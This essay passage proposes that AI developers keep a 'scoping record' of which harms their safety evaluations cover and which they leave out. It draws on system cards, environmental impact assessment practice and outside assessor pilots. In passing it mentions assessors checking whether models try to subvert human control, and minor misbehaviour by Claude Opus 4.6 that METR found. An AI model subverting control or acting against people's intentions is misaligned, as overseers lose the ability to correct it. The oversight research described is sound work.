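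The test, however, measures what the model writes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that an AI grader checks whether each response breaks the company's rules. The share of acceptable responses rose from 50.7% for the August version of the model to 97.6% for the October version, so unacceptable responses fell by 95%. OpenAI estimated that they fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who reviewed difficult examples found 42% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o, an older model.

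These figures use different baselines, so they need not match. But the test was likely to show a large improvement. OpenAI had built it from conversations that existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score, and it used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97.6% therefore shows that the answers followed OpenAI's rules, but clinicians would not necessarily approve of nearly all of them.

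ChatGPT could also pass the test by encouraging a lonely man to phone his sister, even if it remained the only one he talked to every night.

A second measure can expose some of these problems. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared test of emotional reliance but better in early measurements of real use. Both results may be right, because the prepared conversations are typically very long and already contain bad answers from older models, whereas most real conversations are less extreme. A company with only one of these measures could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other kind of conversation.

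When a harm is diffuse, the part researchers can measure may also come to stand for the whole. If the 19% gap in young people's employment closed next year, a minister might announce that AI was no longer hurting young workers. Those workers could all have jobs and still be learning less than earlier generations, because AI writes their first drafts. Before adopting a measure, a team can try to describe a situation in which the score improves while the harm gets worse. If that is easy, the team needs another measure that would detect the worsening harm.

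### When to monitor or change policy instead

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that developers and regulators rely too much on testing models, because many serious failures build up over time and involve people and institutions as well as software. One such failure, which they call "calibration debt", occurs when people trust a system a little more each time it works, until they rely on it more than the evidence justifies. The model's answers may not have changed, so testing them again would reveal nothing. They want organisations to track safety over long periods and make sure that human reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to overrule an AI system. Their paper is an argument, and they don't estimate how common these failures are.

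Monitoring works best when a harm develops slowly enough for someone to notice and reverse it. It would be a poor substitute for testing whether a model helps novices to make biological weapons, because a single success could do irreversible harm. Emotional reliance, like manipulation, needs both testing and monitoring. Testers can catch a model that encourages exclusive attachment, but they have to observe users over time to learn whether people become attached anyway.

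Monitoring is also difficult when a problem is rare. Suppose 150 out of 100,000 users are unhealthily attached to a chatbot, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A company that counted flags would overestimate the problem more than sevenfold, and a small change in the detector could look like a change in users' behaviour. Checking a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations by hand would help correct the estimate, but it takes staff time and raises privacy concerns.

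Public policy is the better response when no single developer could fix the problem even with perfect information. If OpenAI withheld a model to protect entry-level jobs, employers could use Claude or Gemini instead. A government could fund training or change the incentives for every employer at once. Developers could still help by supplying evidence. Payroll records don't show what workers use AI for, but Anthropic can sort Claude conversations by subject. A government deciding which jobs to support would learn more from both sources than from either alone.

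## Recording exclusions and having the scope reviewed

Any team will leave some harms unstudied, however many methods it has. Someone who reads the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards can't tell whether the companies considered power centralisation and decided against studying it, or never thought of it. A scoping record would make this clear by listing every candidate harm in a table, studied or not. For each harm it studies, the developer names the evaluation, since only about a third of safety benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they cover. For each of the others, it gives one of five reasons, each of which commits it to an action.

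### Five reasons for leaving a harm out

| Reason | What the developer writes down | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Judged small | The estimated harm, as a range, and who estimated it | Checks whether the top of the range would change the choice of studies, and estimates again as use grows |
| No credible pathway | The link that seems to be missing from the chain of causes | Watches for evidence that the link exists |
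| No method | The best available study, its cost and how little it would resolve | Funds research, takes precautions or monitors use |
| No data | Who holds the data | Asks for the data, or asks the holder to run the test |
| Outside the remit | Who is responsible instead | Confirms that they are studying the harm, and takes it back if they aren't |

Developers will mostly record "no method" as the reason for excluding harms that are hard to measure, so they should always have to state what they will do about those harms instead. If the harm could be sudden and irreversible, the developer should take precautions, such as withholding a feature. If the harm is slow and people can recover from it, monitoring may be enough while researchers work on a better test.

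If a study exists but costs too much for what it would resolve, the exclusion also belongs under "no method". A team that has nowhere to record that reason may call the harm small instead, adjusting its estimate to fit the budget.

Of the reasons for excluding a harm, "outside the remit" is the easiest to abuse. OpenAI notes in its *Preparedness Framework* that its other safety work deals with many harms below the framework's bar for severity. That may well be true, but readers need to know which team deals with which harm. Otherwise two teams can each assume that the other is handling it, much as the US Supreme Court assumed that other agencies would review the drilling in Utah.

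Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The claims in a scoping record are more modest. For example, an auditor can easily find out whether a developer ever asked a hospital for data, even though the auditor may have no way to verify that a model will stay under human control.

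Some evaluators already record one or two exclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, one heading in the report marks the indirect undermining of human control as "not in scope".

### Three sample entries

The developer and all the estimates below are invented. The points use the same scale as those in the budget example, where cyber misuse scored 40.

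| | Loss of skill | Help with nuclear weapons | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | The model writes first drafts, junior analysts stop practising, and after two years they can't spot a bad analysis | The model explains secret design steps to a group that has fissile material | Training and running the model uses electricity, and power stations emit carbon dioxide |
| Estimated harm | 10 to 100 points | 1 to 200 points | 5 to 20 points |
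| Studied? | No | No | No |
| Reason | No method | No data | Outside the remit |
| Grounds | The best study costs 4 units and would resolve 15% of the uncertainty | Only people with security clearance can judge the answers | The safety team doesn't run the data centres |
| Next step | Pay for a one-year pilot of a better method, and survey 500 regular users every six months | Ask a government agency to run the test, and block such requests meanwhile | Ask the infrastructure team to publish a figure with the next system card |
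| Who answers for it | Head of research on social effects | Head of security policy | Head of infrastructure |
| Reopen if | The new method would resolve at least 39% of the uncertainty | The agency refuses or reports a problem | The system card comes out without a figure |

The energy column shows why a developer should have to pick a reason for an exclusion. The developer pays the electricity bills, so it can't honestly choose "no method" or "no data". It can say that another team is responsible, but then that team has to produce a number by a set date.

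The nuclear entry would also let outsiders know that the harm had been studied, even though the result is secret. The developer can record both facts once an agency has run the test.

### Outside checks in impact assessment

A developer that writes its own record could still leave out an awkward row. Environmental assessors have several ways to let outsiders find it.

In the UK, a developer can ask the planning authority for a scoping opinion, a formal statement of what the environmental assessment should cover. The authority consults expert public bodies and normally has five weeks to answer. The request is optional, but a developer that gets an opinion must base its environmental statement on it. The authority can therefore add an effect to the assessment before the work starts.

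An outside reviewer with the power to add a harm to the scope also needs a reason to insist that it be assessed. At Horse Hill, Surrey County Council issued a scoping opinion that covered the oil's warming potential but then didn't enforce it. Almost five years after the approval, a court ruled it unlawful.

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, a permanent independent foundation, checks the scientific quality of assessments. For each case it assembles a group of professors, researchers and consultants. The group can advise at any stage, and the law sometimes requires its advice, but officials don't have to follow it.

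Members of the public usually get to comment on the finished report. They may know about effects that the experts missed, but by then the developer has spent its budget, and adding an effect to the report would delay the decision.

There is little evidence on how well these checks work. *Strengthening Environmental Decision Making through Legislation* (van der Zee, 2023) examined whether Dutch and EU law counters the biases of the people involved. One such bias is a tendency to form opinions from the information at hand, even when we know it is one-sided. People who see only one side are also more confident than people who see both. An official who reads a developer's favourable report may therefore approve the project without wondering what the report omits.

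The study looked for three remedies: stronger expertise, frequent feedback on whether predictions came true, and "nominal group" decisions, in which people write down their own judgements before discussing them. It drew on laws, court rulings, earlier research and interviews with 11 people, including four government employees, four consultants and two staff of the Netherlands Commission. Van der Zee concluded that neither Dutch nor EU law encourages these remedies enough, and that Dutch law was encouraging them less as the government cut its requirements back towards the EU minimum.

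This is a qualitative study of one country, so it can't show how many missing effects outside reviewers catch. But it explains why review may catch fewer than we'd hope. The public and judges have biases too, and they rely on information the assessment produced. Almost all of the 68 impact statements that Singh and colleagues examined involved some consultation, but they still had large gaps.

### Who sets the scope for AI reviewers

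The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to look for missing harms. A company must assess the four risks that the Code names and list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, risks to the environment and concentration of power. The company must consider incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

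Outsiders can therefore get a harm onto the first list, but the company decides whether it reaches the second. Companies can also cite EU law to justify rejecting slow harms, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. For example, a company could argue that loss of skills doesn't qualify because people could lose skills by relying on any competent chatbot.

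Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives a reviewer much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, so they could presumably point out a missing harm, though nothing obliges the company to study it.

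So far, METR has mostly examined risks that Anthropic had already chosen. Two of its reviews each cover one section of Anthropic's August risk report. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In March, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR evidently does find and publish gaps, but these were in the study of a risk Anthropic had already chosen.

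OpenAI decided what it wanted outside assessors to test before it announced who they would be. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas for assessors to work on. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. All four are working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring.

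Some assessors can choose what to examine within those subjects. The agreement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lets METR set its own priorities, but only for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

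Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to a review of scope. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce might find that OpenAI has no test for a certain kind of deception, but its task doesn't include asking why OpenAI doesn't study loss of skill. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Other reviewers could do the same for harms they asked a company to add to its evaluations.

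Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

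The limits also follow from what OpenAI thinks outside testing is for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about important capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI hopes they will also protect against blind spots, but an assessor who only checks claims won't find a harm the company has made no claims about. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, such as the system tested, the tools it could use and the checks on the results, but the list doesn't include which harms were left out.

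From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company followed its own published framework, a company that never listed dependence as a harm could pass every year. If lawmakers or regulators also required a scoping record, auditors could check the company's reasons for excluding harms and ask about any the record doesn't mention.

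### What a record and a review would cost

A five-week scoping opinion for every model would take about half the time between two major releases in autumn 2026. Reviewing the scope once a year for each model family, with a short update for each release, would be more practical.

The record can be short. Covering 24 harms at 60 words each would take 1,440 words, or about three pages, compared with roughly 210 pages in Anthropic's card. But reviewers may keep asking developers to cover more harms, and developers may respond with more tests, as happened with British impact statements. A reviewer who wants to add a harm should therefore have to estimate its size, just as developers must.

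Legal exposure is a harder problem. Fear of lawsuits leads British environmental assessors to include too much, but it gives AI developers nearly the opposite incentive. Few laws require a developer to study emotional dependence, but a record that it estimated the harm and did nothing could help someone sue. Its lawyers may prefer to write "judged small" or omit the entry. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using honest entries as evidence, but that would also weaken the claims of people whom a company knowingly neglected.

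Another option is to publish each harm and reason but show the estimates only to a reviewer. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which can be difficult. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day to ask for a confidential copy. A scoping record should cause less trouble, because a company doesn't have to reveal how it trains models to explain why it didn't study dependence.

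Reviewers may also share the developer's blind spots. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, and people who have them may understand the technology better than anyone else available, but they probably also worry about the same risks as the developer.

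Even a proposal from outside the companies has a similar focus. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. That scope makes sense for assessors who work inside a company and can see its systems, but they are badly placed to notice harms outside it, such as care home residents no longer phoning their families.

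A review of scope therefore needs different people from a review of alignment tests, perhaps including a doctor, a labour economist and some heavy users. If they list harms before they see the developer's record, as in the nominal group technique, they are less likely to consider only the harms in that record.

### When to reopen the scope

A British developer must base its environmental statement on the latest scoping opinion, but only while the project stays materially the same. AI developers could apply a similar test to their products. For instance, when OpenAI added always-on agents to Astra, any entry that assumed people used it one conversation at a time needed to be reviewed.

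Growth in users can matter as much as a new feature. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a chatbot with a million users harms 100 people, and one with 500 million harms 50,000. An entry marked "judged small" should state the number of users above which the estimate no longer holds. Evaluators should reopen other entries when new methods or data become available. For example, anyone assessing a road would have had reason to reopen an entry for severance when the New York index appeared, after 18 years or more of recording "no method".

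An incident should reopen the scope straight away, even if it happened at another company. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether organisations use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. In July 2026, METR set out what outside investigators should ask after a model acts against people's intentions and what access they might need. Investigators could also ask whether the scoping record listed the harm. If it was listed as "judged small", the estimate was probably wrong, and the team should check other estimates made the same way. If it wasn't listed, the team needs a better way of finding candidate harms.

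Loss of skill may never cause an incident, so the record also needs a fixed review date and someone assigned to look for risks to add. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* assigned a dedicated workstream to find "unknown unknowns", or new categories of risk as they emerged. Staff in a similar workstream could propose additions at the yearly review, where outsiders could see which ones the company turned down.
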